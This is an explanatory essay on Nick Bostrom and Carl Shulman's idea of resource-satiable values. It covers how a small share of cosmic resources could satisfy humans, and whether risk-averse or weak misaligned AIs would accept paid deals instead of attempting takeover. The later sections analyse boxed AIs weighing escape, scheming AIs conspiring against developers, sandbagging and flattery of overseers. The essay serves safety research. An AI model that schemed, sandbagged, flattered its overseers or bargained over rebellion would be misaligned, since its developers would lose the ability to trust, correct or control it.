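# Resource-satiable values and cooperation between humans and AIs in the work of Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman

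## What resource-satiable values are and where Bostrom and Shulman discuss them

A resource-satiable value is one that a limited amount of resources can fulfil almost completely. A resource-insatiable value is one that more resources always fulfil further, for example in proportion to the amount. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, who worked together at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, have used this distinction to consider how humans might share the world with artificial minds. These could be AIs with their own goals, or digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. If advanced technology opens up resources on an astronomical scale, a party with satiable values could get nearly everything it wants from a tiny fraction of them, and the rest could go to parties with insatiable values.

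Many private hopes are satiable. A parent who wants a good life for herself and her children needs a home, food, medicine, schooling, safety and some free time. The first money she gets makes an enormous difference to whether she can meet these needs, but a family that already has a hundred million dollars gains very little from a second hundred million.

An AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of a goal gone wrong, has insatiable values, because the billionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first. Values that are neither silly nor hostile can also be insatiable. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) gives the example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total happiness. On that view, one more happy mind adds as much value to a world of ten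 billion happy minds as to a world of ten. Bostrom suspects that such theories stay insatiable even if resources are infinite.

### Two utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. Let x be the share of all resources that goes to some value, from 0 to 1. The simplest insatiable value is linear, u(x) = x, so twice the resources are twice as good. A simple satiable value is u(x) = x/(x + k), where k is the share at which the value is half fulfilled. If k is one millionth, a figure chosen for illustration, then one millionth of all resources gives a utility of 0.5 under the satiable function but only 0.000001 under the linear one.

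| Share of all resources | Linear: u(x) = x | Saturating: u(x) = x/(x + k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one millionth) | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.990 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.999999 |

If an agent with the saturating function holds 0.01% of all resources, it has about 99% of the value it could ever get. The other 99.99% would add about one percentage point.

The shape of an agent's utility curve also determines how it treats risk. In a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, Bostrom said that an agent with insatiable values would stake the world on an even chance of doubling it. Strictly, an agent with linear utility is indifferent at even odds, because a 50% chance of 2x is worth x to it, and it accepts if the odds are any better. If the saturating agent with its 0.01% were offered double or nothing, winning would raise its utility from 0.990 to 0.995 and losing would reduce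 it to zero, so it should refuse unless its chance of winning is above 99.5%.

People seem to feel the same way about power. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) observe that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so an agent that valued power linearly would be indifferent between them.

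Risk aversion in resources, the preference for a smaller sure amount over a gamble with a larger expected amount, is a weaker property than satiability. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, defines it as treating resources as having diminishing marginal utility, and gives the example of an AI that takes $40 for sure over a half-chance of $100. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money would also take the $40, which gives it a utility of about 6.3, compared with an expected 5 from the gamble. Yet its utility never levels off, and with 0.01% of all resources it would have only 1% of the utility it would get from having all of them.

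Calling a value satiable is informative only together with the amount at which it levels off. Bostrom and colleagues speak of values with diminishing returns "over reasonable expenditure brackets". They cite an estimate that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars lie within reach of a civilisation with mature technology. One millionth of that is 10^12 to 10^14 stars, more than the Milky Way contains. For amounts far smaller than k, the saturating function is practically a straight line, so an agent with this k would be close to risk-neutral about anything on Earth. It would be satiable by cosmic standards but would gamble with a planet much as the paperclip maximiser does.

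Real agents probably care about more than one thing. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence with anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences. It would prefer not to share the universe, because keeping all of it would leave more to spend on any preferences that "aren't fundamentally satiable". Such preferences do give it a reason to take more, even after the satiable ones are met, but the strength of that reason depends on their weight. Suppose the saturating function makes up 90% of an agent's utility and the linear one 10%. With 0.01% of all resources, the agent's utility is about 0.89, and taking everything would raise it to 1. A purely linear agent starting with the same share would go from almost 0 to 1.

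### Cheap preferences and super-beneficiaries

It is easy to confuse a satiable preference with one that takes few resources to satisfy. The clearest example of the second kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is a digital mind's desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. Another mind wants a particular red button pressed at least once. The preference about stars is of both kinds, because it is already satisfied and more resources could not satisfy it any further.

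A value is cheap if reaching some level of satisfaction takes few resources, and satiable if little is left to gain after that. It can have either property without the other. A single paperclip takes almost no resources to make, but a wish for as many as possible is insatiable. Someone who wants one monument the size of a galaxy, and would be entirely content with it, has a satiable value that would take enormous resources to satisfy. Practical proposals tend to need both properties. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences where this takes few resources, partly because the AI then has less to gain from disempowering them. Satisfying those preferences would not remove the motive to disempower developers if the AI also had an open-ended wish.

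Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary, which is a separate concept, as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They chose the word to replace "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. An early draft by Shulman and Bostrom used "utility monsters" in its abstract, but they came to think the term was pejorative and potentially offensive.

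A super-beneficiary is a being that turns resources into well-being very efficiently. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life per unit of energy, but this efficiency doesn't determine whether any of the ten minds would want more resources. Some might, because a mind that pays for faster hardware gets more subjective years of life per calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from this to be close to linear at low speeds, with costs rising as speeds near the limits of technology. Other super-beneficiaries would satiate immediately. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a mind that wants only that fourteen stars exist does extremely well on almost no resources.

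A world full of such easily pleased minds could still have unlimited demand for resources. Anyone who wants to maximize total well-being can always use more hardware to create more of them, and the minds may copy themselves unprompted. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the word "insatiable" once, when it says that rapid population growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that the chapter conflates one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. The criticism is fair, and it matters here because the remedy for a single insatiable mind lies in its preferences, whereas the remedy for an unlimited number of contented minds has to involve reproduction.

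### The texts

The reasoning predates most of these terms. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would tend towards the same "drives", such as acquiring resources. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) replied that an AI unsure of defeating humanity might have reason to cooperate instead. He suggested that if robustly safe AI proved infeasible, developers could still reduce the danger by building systems that a small amount of resources would satiate.

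Anna Salamon took up the theme in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk at the AGI-11 conference in 2011 that she described as joint work with Shulman and "mostly his". Designers may want an AI to act on their standards, but an early system has not yet learned the concepts it would need to represent them. The talk starts from this difficulty, which Shulman calls a "bootstrap problem" in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*. Salamon's first example is a young AI, stuck in a box, that must decide whether to attempt an escape it thinks has an 80% chance of success. The talk was part of the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both were on the staff when it was called the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2014) later released the video and transcript.

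The phrase "resource-satiable" goes back at least to December 2014, when Bostrom used it in the *Hail Mary* paper and cited Shulman's 2010 manuscript for the idea. The paper proposes a fallback in case nobody works out in time how to give a superintelligent AI human values. Designers would give the AI an additional goal that it cannot achieve alone but that alien superintelligences could achieve with very few resources. An example is the existence of a certain small data file, which Bostrom calls a "cookie", in every region of the universe. The AI would then have a reason to trade influence over its own conduct for cookies, even with partners it can never contact and whose behaviour it can only predict (acausal trade). Some of those partners might care a little about humans.

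Bostrom combines the two goals in a formula. For non-negative U₁ it reads

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

where U₁ is the AI's main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, γ is the weight on cookies and ε is a negligible term that keeps the wish alive if U₁ is zero. Now suppose that the main goal has gone wrong and the AI wants paperclips. It controls 10^11 galaxies, and γ is 0.1. Bostrom says it would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies to persuade 1% of the alien AIs to bake. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of that surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the decision power within that group. A thousand galaxies would still go to human benefit.

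The figure of a thousand galaxies should be a hundred, because raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 with γ at 0.1 multiplies U by 1.001, which is worth about 10^8 galaxies. The correction barely affects the argument, because the argument rests on human values being satiable, so that people who want good lives would be nearly as satisfied with a hundred galaxies as with a thousand. Bostrom limits this claim to "some parts" of human values. He adds that, to the extent that human values are satiable, designing a superintelligence to give them at least some weight may matter more than making sure it gives weight to nothing else.

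*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, applies the phrase "resource-satiable", earlier used in discussing alien AIs, to government. The first version dates from 2016 and version 4.3 from 2018, and Oxford University Press published the paper in a collection in 2020. The three thank Shulman, among others, for comments. The paper introduces the term epsilon-magnanimity, which means giving a minute share of resources to satiable values that few people oppose.

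Shulman and Bostrom's two joint works use this reasoning but not the phrase "resource-satiable values". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* was a draft in 2020 and became a chapter of the Oxford volume *Rethinking Moral Status* in 2021. Version 1.8 does not contain the word "satiable", but the chapter's proposal to leave humans a very small share of a vast total makes sense only if ordinary human values are satiable.

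*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) makes the same proposal, again without using the word. It is a long list of claims about consciousness, rights, security and the distribution of wealth, first drafted in 2020 and circulated in 2022. Version 1.21 is dated 2023. The list is the working outline of a book that Bostrom and Shulman abandoned, which is why many entries are a single line with no argument. They put the propositions forward "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence, so a line from the list is weaker evidence of what either man believes than a worked argument in the chapter.

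## How a small share could satisfy human values

### Great wealth and the danger of a zero share

Superintelligent AI could make the world so rich that satisfying many human values would cost only a small fraction of world output. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a basic income of $40,000 a year for every human being. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018, that comes to about $304 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. Divided equally, this would have given each person only $11,000 or $17,000, respectively. If output rose to about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, the $40,000 income would take just 5% of it.

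Growth on that scale means about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, has argued that output could double every year or even every month once there are brain emulations with human-level intelligence. The usual objections to a basic income, that it takes too much from taxpayers and discourages work, would be weaker in such an economy.

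The calculation counts only human recipients. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if fast-multiplying digital minds had an equal claim to the income, an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to survive. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few regard this as discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. Another solution would be to reserve a fixed share of all resources for humans, since that share would not depend on the number of digital minds.

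The size of the share may matter much less than whether there is one. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid achieves little more than one that gives nothing. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether it gave 0.1%, 1% or 10% might then hardly matter, but giving something rather than nothing would matter enormously. They make the same point about a social planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for meat and only a little about animals. She permits factory farming while the country is poor but begins to restrict it once the country is rich enough, which a planner who did not care about animals at all would never do.

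They conclude that in a very rich world, making zero altruism unlikely is more important than raising the average amount. The saturating utility function from the previous section, which reaches half its maximum at one millionth of all resources, shows why. A coin toss between 1% of everything and nothing gives an average share of 0.5% and an expected utility of 0.5. A guaranteed 0.01% is a fiftieth of that average share but has a utility of 0.99.

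This is the reasoning behind epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. It covers a resource-satiable value only if the value has at least a little support, nobody directly opposes it, and it competes with more popular values only for resources. Concern for farm animals could meet these conditions once meat substitutes are good and cheap. But a wish that nobody should ever eat meat would still fail them, because meat-eaters oppose the aim itself and more resources wouldn't change that.

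Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for wanting such a future. Many people alive now would prefer it, especially those whose satiable interests lose out today because resources are scarce. Aiming for it is also prudent under moral uncertainty, since a powerful actor who thinks some neglected value might be right can honour it with a trivial share of their resources. And anyone who wants to be generous, or at least "to not be a complete jerk", has a reason to ensure it. Such a future could come about if many actors with different values each kept some influence, or if one extremely powerful actor happened to be magnanimous, though the second route is riskier because it depends on a single actor's character.

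### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom apply similar reasoning to humans and super-beneficiaries, the beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. They compare three policies, which Bostrom and Shulman repeat in the *Propositions*:

- (A) humans get 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, favours B, where super-beneficiaries get all the resources. A simple version would even let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. But the sum grows in proportion to the resources super-beneficiaries hold, so C, where they get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%, is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom say that from an ordinary human perspective, C may be "90+%" as desirable as A, where humans get everything.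 This is because digital minds would create so much wealth that 0.01% of it would far exceed everything humans have now.

Human values are satiable, so humans can give up 99.99% of the resources and lose less than a tenth of the value. Utilitarian values are insatiable, so a utilitarian loses value in exact proportion to the resources given up, which is tolerable only because the utilitarian gives up so little.

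Shulman and Bostrom give four reasons for making C more likely at the expense of both A and B: to hedge against moral error, to reflect moral pluralism, to take account of game theory, and "simply as a matter of realpolitik". They think it plausible that, because of possible moral error, one should set something aside for existing humans even if one believes that super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of it. To illustrate the game-theoretic reason, suppose a coin toss decided between A and B, and each side considered the other's favourite worthless. Each side would then have an expected score of 50%, whereas C would give the human side 90% and the utilitarian side 99.99%. The human side should therefore prefer C unless it is more than 90% sure of getting A, and the utilitarian side should prefer C unless it is more than 99.99% sure of getting B.

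Besides dividing resources, Shulman and Bostrom would include measures in the compromise against creating superhumanly bad lives, even if humans had to give something up. Advanced technology could produce misery as efficiently as happiness. Utilitarians and many others badly want to avoid such lives, and humanity can thrive without anyone creating them.

### Which values can share

Policy C pairs a satiable value with an insatiable one. The same two utility functions, saturating and linear, show how other pairings would fare.

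| Values of the two sides | Division | Utility of each side |
|---|---|---|
| Both satiable | 50% and 50% | 0.999998 and 0.999998 |
| One satiable, one insatiable | 0.01% and 99.99% | 0.990 and 0.9999 |
| Both insatiable | 50% and 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Two sides with resource-satiable values can accept almost any division of resources. If they still fight, the cause is probably something other than scarcity, such as mistrust or a direct clash of aims.

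Two insatiable sides that want the same resources gain nothing by dividing them, because each values half of the resources exactly as much as an even chance of getting them all. A compromise can do better only if the sides want different things or share some aims.

The parties might want resources in different places and at different times. On total views in population ethics, a good life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it. Bostrom and Shulman infer that whatever influence such views receive could mostly concern "faraway galaxies in the distant future". A party with an unlimited appetite for resources near Earth, and soon, could then get nearly everything it cared about. This division would not help if both parties valued every galaxy equally.

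Compromise between a side with resource-satiable values and a side without them is easier because the satiable side can have the part of the universe it cares about most. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an example in which people with common-sense ethics turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Both groups come very close to their ideal.

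Shared aims can also help. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of two people who each own a galaxy, one caring only about pleasure and the other only about freedom. If they could design a society that was 99.999% as good as possible by both standards, and built it in both galaxies, each would get about twice as much value as alone, which is the most two such traders can gain. The gains can be far larger when many people share a goal that each values only slightly. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, which everyone values. If they all build happy civilisations instead of simulations, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something she values a thousandth as much, so she gains a thousandfold. But each would do even better if the others switched and she kept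 her own galaxy for simulations, which is why Forethought favours taxation over voluntary contracts.

Where insatiable parties have no such overlap, bargaining power is likely to settle the division. Shulman and Bostrom consider using hypothetical bargaining to weigh the preferences of very different minds. This would stop super-beneficiaries from dominating beyond their actual power, but it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their strength. The same worry applies to policy C, because game theory and realpolitik support a human share only while humans have some power. If humans had none, the case for their share would rest on the possibility of moral error and on pluralism.

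### Minimum shares

In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity, calling the arguments for them plausible but "decreasingly strong". Everybody should have at least a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming posthuman. Everybody should also have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no extraterrestrials have a claim to it. Present humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, perhaps 10%, spread broadly among people.

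Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, so a quadrillionth share would give each person between 1,000 and 100,000 stars. The Sun alone gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. Shares for eight billion people would come to 0.0008% of the total, about a twelfth of what humans get under policy C. They would still require at least eight trillion stars, many more than the Milky Way contains, so the division in *Convergence and Compromise* would fall short of this minimum.

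The 10% share is a thousand times the human share in policy C, and would give each of eight billion people between 12.5 million and 1.25 billion stars. From a total utilitarian's perspective, it would lose a tenth of all possible value. On the saturating function, moving from 0.01% to 10% raises human utility only from 0.990 to 0.99999. Satiability therefore can't justify the larger share, which needs some other support, such as fairness or a margin of safety in case human values are less satiable than they seem.

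### Is 0.01% really 90% as good?

Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they arrive at "90+%". Even if an economy produces a vast amount per human, it doesn't follow that 0.01% of the output is nearly as good for humans as all of it. He guesses that the missing premise is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that more resources help little once everyone has a very high standard of living.

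He is right that the argument is missing, and diminishing returns alone would not supply it. With square-root utility, 0.01% of resources gives only 1% of the value of having everything. With logarithmic utility, it gives about 87%, if zero is set at humanity's present power use and the total is the output of 10^18 stars like the Sun. With the saturating curve, it gives more than 90% if the halfway point is below about 0.001% of all resources. On the lower estimate of reachable stars, that halfway point is roughly 1,400 stars for each of eight billion people, so Shulman and Bostrom's figure holds for anyone who would be half satisfied with less.

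Mathers also sees a tension with Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*. There Bostrom doubts that resources above some level would make only a small difference to a human's well-being, because a technologically advanced world might have invented new and very resource-intensive ways to live well. Mathers grants that this is no outright contradiction, since Bostrom says only that it may be so and the 90% figure is tentative too. Resource-intensive pleasures would raise the halfway point, but a person could use the output of a thousand stars on them before the 90% figure was threatened. Pleasures that keep growing with resources and never level off are a more serious problem for the figure.

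Status is another possible exception. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "plastic" world, in which technology can provide almost anything on demand. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, discussing the book in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), notes that positional goods remain limited even there, because only one person can come first in a contest. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If each wants more than the other, no amount of wealth will satisfy both. Their wishes also fall outside epsilon-magnanimity, because each directly opposes the other's aim.

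Yet rivalry among humans has little effect on the comparison between A and C, because some people can rank first and others last whether humans share 0.01% of the universe or own all of it. Policy C would disappoint only those who want to outrank the digital minds. It is hard to guess how many people want that, but the wish to remain the leading species is probably not rare.

Selfish wishes that are linear in resources pose the hardest challenge. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that someone can coherently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies. *Moral public goods* adds that very rich people would quickly saturate their other preferences, so even a weak linear preference would direct most of their spending. In its model, utility is the square root of spending on basic goods plus 0.025 for every dollar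 spent on simulations of oneself, with a tiny third term for shared goods. Someone with these preferences would spend only $400 on basic goods, because beyond that point a dollar adds more utility when spent on simulations. If she owned $100 trillion, 0.01% of her fortune would therefore be worth only about 0.01% as much to her as the whole.

That result depends on the model's assumption that she trades comfort for simulations at the same rate however rich she becomes. The agent in the previous section whose linear wish had a weight of only 10% still got about 89% from a 0.01% share. Forethought is "massively uncertain" about what people's preferences would look like. It also considers people who spend fixed fractions of their wealth on private and shared goods whatever the prices, as many seem to do today. Logarithmic utility in each good, the curve that scored 87%, produces that pattern.

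Billionaires' giving today is weak evidence of how easily wealth satisfies people's private wishes. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth would earn at a 5% real return. If their private wishes were close to saturation, one might expect them to give much more. But 6% is well above zero, and epsilon-magnanimity requires only a tiny share.

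In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, defends a division much like policy C. He argues that humans have no especially strong preference for using a significant share of the universe, because distant resources would take a very long time to reach and common-sense morality is mostly concerned with Earth and its surroundings. Humans could therefore keep the solar system and a large slice of other resources while AIs directed the rest towards moral ends. This plausibly describes what people want now, but their preferences might change if they could actually acquire a galaxy. Adelstein adds that people would be content only if nobody used the remaining resources for something ghastly, such as giant torture chambers. Giving humans a larger share would not satisfy that preference, because it concerns how the rest is used.

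## When an AI with satiable goals would prefer a deal to a conflict

An AI might reject even a generous share of resources if it thinks it can take everything by force. Shulman's reply to Omohundro concerns AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. The lower such an AI's chance of winning, the less reason it has to attack. Its choice depends on whether cooperating or fighting has the higher expected value, counting both victory and defeat. Shulman also suggested that humans could commit to treating a potentially threatening AI so well that it would gain little more from victory than from peace.

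In the abstract for the 2011 talk, Shulman considers AIs of different strengths. If humans securely control the resources that an AI wants, it can get them only by complying with human requests, whatever its goals are. Designers could then choose goals that are simple to engineer. But a sufficiently powerful AI could seize the resources. The proposal concerns AIs between these extremes, which face real uncertainty about whether they would win a conflict.

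The boxed AI in Salamon's talk is one of these. It thinks it has an 80% chance of success. If it fails, humans shut it down, and if it cooperates, it receives a reward, which her slide showed as a lollipop. It values the universe more than the lollipop but is more certain of getting the lollipop.

### The condition for accepting a deal

Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of winning, s the share of resources that humans offer it, and q its estimate of the chance that they will pay. Suppose that the AI gets nothing if it loses or if humans cheat it, and that having nothing has a utility of zero. Fighting is then worth p·u(1) and the offer is worth q·u(s), so the AI accepts if

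q·u(s) ≥ p·u(1).

For an AI with linear utility, this means s ≥ p/q. For an AI with the saturating function u(s) = s/(s + k), solving for s gives, to a very close approximation,

s ≥ kp/(q − p),

provided that q is clearly larger than p. With k at one millionth, as before, the smallest acceptable shares are:

| Chance of winning (p) | Chance of payment (q) | Linear AI | Saturating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
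| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.01 millionths |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 4 millionths |
| 80% | 90% | 89% | 8 millionths |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 99 millionths |
| 80% | 70% | no share is enough | no share is enough |

The smallest share the saturating AI would accept rises about 25-fold as its chance of winning a conflict increases from 80% to 99%, but humans still keep more than 99.99% of everything. That minimum doubles if the AI's trust in humans falls from 100% to 90%. If q is below p, neither AI accepts any offer, because even the whole universe would be worth only q·u(1), which is less than the p·u(1) that fighting is worth.

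An AI that values resources linearly could still make a deal with humans whose values are satiable. If the AI had an 80% chance of winning a conflict, fighting would give humans a 20% chance of keeping everything, which is worth 0.2 on the saturating curve. Giving the AI 80% of the universe and keeping the rest would be worth 0.999995 to them. But they would then have to trust an AI that owned that much not to take the remaining 20%.

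On the lower estimate of 10^18 reachable stars, promising even four millionths means promising four trillion stars, which nobody alive can hand over. Salamon warned that humans might break such a deal on purpose, or that their society might be too unstable to keep it. She thought AIs would have more reason to trust small promises that humans can keep quickly.

### How common such AIs would be

Shulman claims in the abstract that very different utility functions would make an AI risk-averse about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. Salamon illustrated this with AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough for all the copies, so the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance.

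If n is vastly larger than that, the AI may start to care about very unlikely possibilities. Suppose it assigns a probability of 10^-20 to strange physics that would let it make 10^200 copies. That possibility outweighs anything it could do with ordinary matter, so it wants resources mainly for physics experiments. Salamon argued that doubling the AI's resources would not make it twice as good at physics, so it would be fairly risk-averse.

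This last step is shaky. Diminishing returns to experiments don't imply that the AI's demand for resources levels off at an amount humans could offer, and an AI that cares about such long odds might want the largest experiment it can build. The exception is also broader than it sounds, because a paperclip maximiser that trusts known physics values resources linearly over everything within its reach. It seems safer to rely on Shulman's further suggestion that designers could deliberately make AIs more risk-averse.

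### Paying AIs a small wage

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill develop that suggestion in *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026. They describe their aim as training AIs to have the "resource-satiable preferences" that Shulman and Bostrom had discussed. They are concerned with misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. At present such an AI has little to lose by rebelling, because developers would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its goals. Paying it a wage to spend as it liked, subject to some vetting, would give it something to lose. But an AI that valued resources linearly and had even odds of winning a conflict would want more than half of the universe in exchange for not rebelling, and it might not believe humans who offered that much.

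Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly the curve flattens. Since this utility never exceeds 1, the acceptance condition gives a minimum payment of (1/α)·ln(q/(q − p)). In their main example α is 0.01, the AI has a 50% chance of winning, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay. An offer of $394 is then enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. Salamon's AI, with its 80% chance of winning and a sure reward, would settle for $161 if it had this utility function. At 99% it would want $461.

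The saturating AI and the CARA AI both have bounded utility, but the saturating AI's utility levels off at trillions of stars and the CARA AI's at a few hundred dollars, which any AI company could pay immediately. Even with an α ten thousand times smaller, the price is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, and Thornley and MacAskill think a day of superintelligent labour would be worth much more than that. They recommend paying well above the minimum, partly to allow for misjudging the AI and partly because its interests may matter morally.

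A CARA agent takes the same gambles no matter how much wealth it has accumulated. But more risk aversion isn't always better. An AI far more cautious than the one in the example would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI content with a few hundred dollars need not be a lazy worker, because a utility function describes an agent's choices between gambles and implies nothing about effort. The AI also need not be timid with other people's money. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious about their own wealth, and design bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money.

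They also argue that wages could discourage sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Suppose doing a piece of safety research honestly would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Payment for the work matters to the AI only if the rebellion fails, which now has a 51% chance of happening. A linear AI would therefore want almost 2% of the universe to do the work, while the CARA AI would do it for $1.99.

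Thornley and MacAskill concede that no wage will restrain an AI that is nearly sure of winning. They hope that by the time AIs are that strong, weaker risk-averse AIs will have helped to align them. They also warn against giving an AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) the goal of maximising human welfare. Such an AI would care so much about the worst outcomes that it might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something even worse.

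### Objections to the wage

In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that risk-averse AIs would do the most valuable work, because solving alignment or coordinating a slowdown of AI development would require taking some risks to acquire resources. Thornley replies that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources, as the traders are. Mallen also argues that developers who in effect bribe an AI can get work only as good as they can measure, which is a serious limitation in safety research. Thornley proposes that developers pay a bonus years later, once they can judge the work.

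Steven Byrnes gives a harder case in the same discussion. A risk-averse AI has to advise humans on how to align a far more powerful successor, which will overpower both the humans and the AI if the project goes wrong. Honest advice protects the AI only if humans recognise that it is good. If they are less likely to recognise this than a rebellion is to succeed, the AI should rebel, and a wage for advice that humans like tempts it to flatter them. Thornley would pay the wage whether or not humans follow the advice, and add the later bonus if they survive and come to approve of it. This removes the reason to flatter, but whether honesty also beats rebellion depends on whether the AI can spend its wage before a catastrophe, or in spite of one.

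Ryan Greenblatt suggests that bolder AIs might have advantages. A weak AI that tried to take over and failed would be far more persuasive evidence of danger than one that quietly accepted a deal, and cautious AIs might keep taking deals until later AIs seized power. Thornley replies that developers could catch AIs attempting a takeover only by running a real risk that one succeeds. Greenblatt agrees that he would probably choose risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones.

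Several readers raise the case of an AI that is almost certain to win. Thornley calculates that a salary worth $800 gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997 out of 1, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. This figure assumes that payment is certain. Once the salary brings the AI close to its maximum utility, the threshold depends almost entirely on how likely the AI thinks humans are to pay. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will keep their word, the threshold falls to about 90%, and no salary can raise it above 90%. One sceptic in the discussion thinks 90% is the most one could expect given existing geopolitics.

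### Weak AIs and the barriers to trade

A low chance of winning can make a deal attractive even to an AI with insatiable goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, is about AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over the world. In a summary of the proposal, Shlegeris says that such AIs "might not have other good options", so developers might be able to pay them to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. Waiting may not help them either, because their successors could have quite different goals.

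This reasoning does not depend on diminishing returns. A linear AI with a 1% chance of winning should accept 1% of everything, which is a hundred times what humans would get under policy C. But a saturating AI with the same odds would accept a hundred-millionth of everything. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* finds the case for deals "extremely strong" if some schemers have diminishing returns at the scale of the universe, because it would take so little to buy them off.

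Alexa Pan examines what might prevent such deals in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026). The two sides may have too little to gain, the AI may distrust the humans, or the humans may distrust the AI. Pan thinks the gains and each side's trust in the other roughly multiply, so a deal fails if any of the three drops to zero.

The gains from a deal may be small because the people negotiating have little to offer. Future generations might gladly give up part of the universe to avoid a takeover, but they can't negotiate now, and a company's safety team has no authority over the resources of the far future. There may also be very little time to make a deal. In one of Pan's scenarios, a developer controls its AI so well that it needs no deal, and then a single jump in capability produces an AI that the developer couldn't buy off with any sum it could credibly offer,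 such as $100 billion. Pan is less than 80% confident that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of terms that both sides would accept.

Another difficulty is that if giving an AI what it wants costs almost nothing, withholding it to extract work may be wrong. An AI that already has everything it wants also has no reason to bargain. This is a bigger problem for buying extra work than for preventing conflict. Redwood Research's satiation proposal, for example, would satisfy an AI's cheap preferences only as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously, so the AI would still have something to lose by rebelling.

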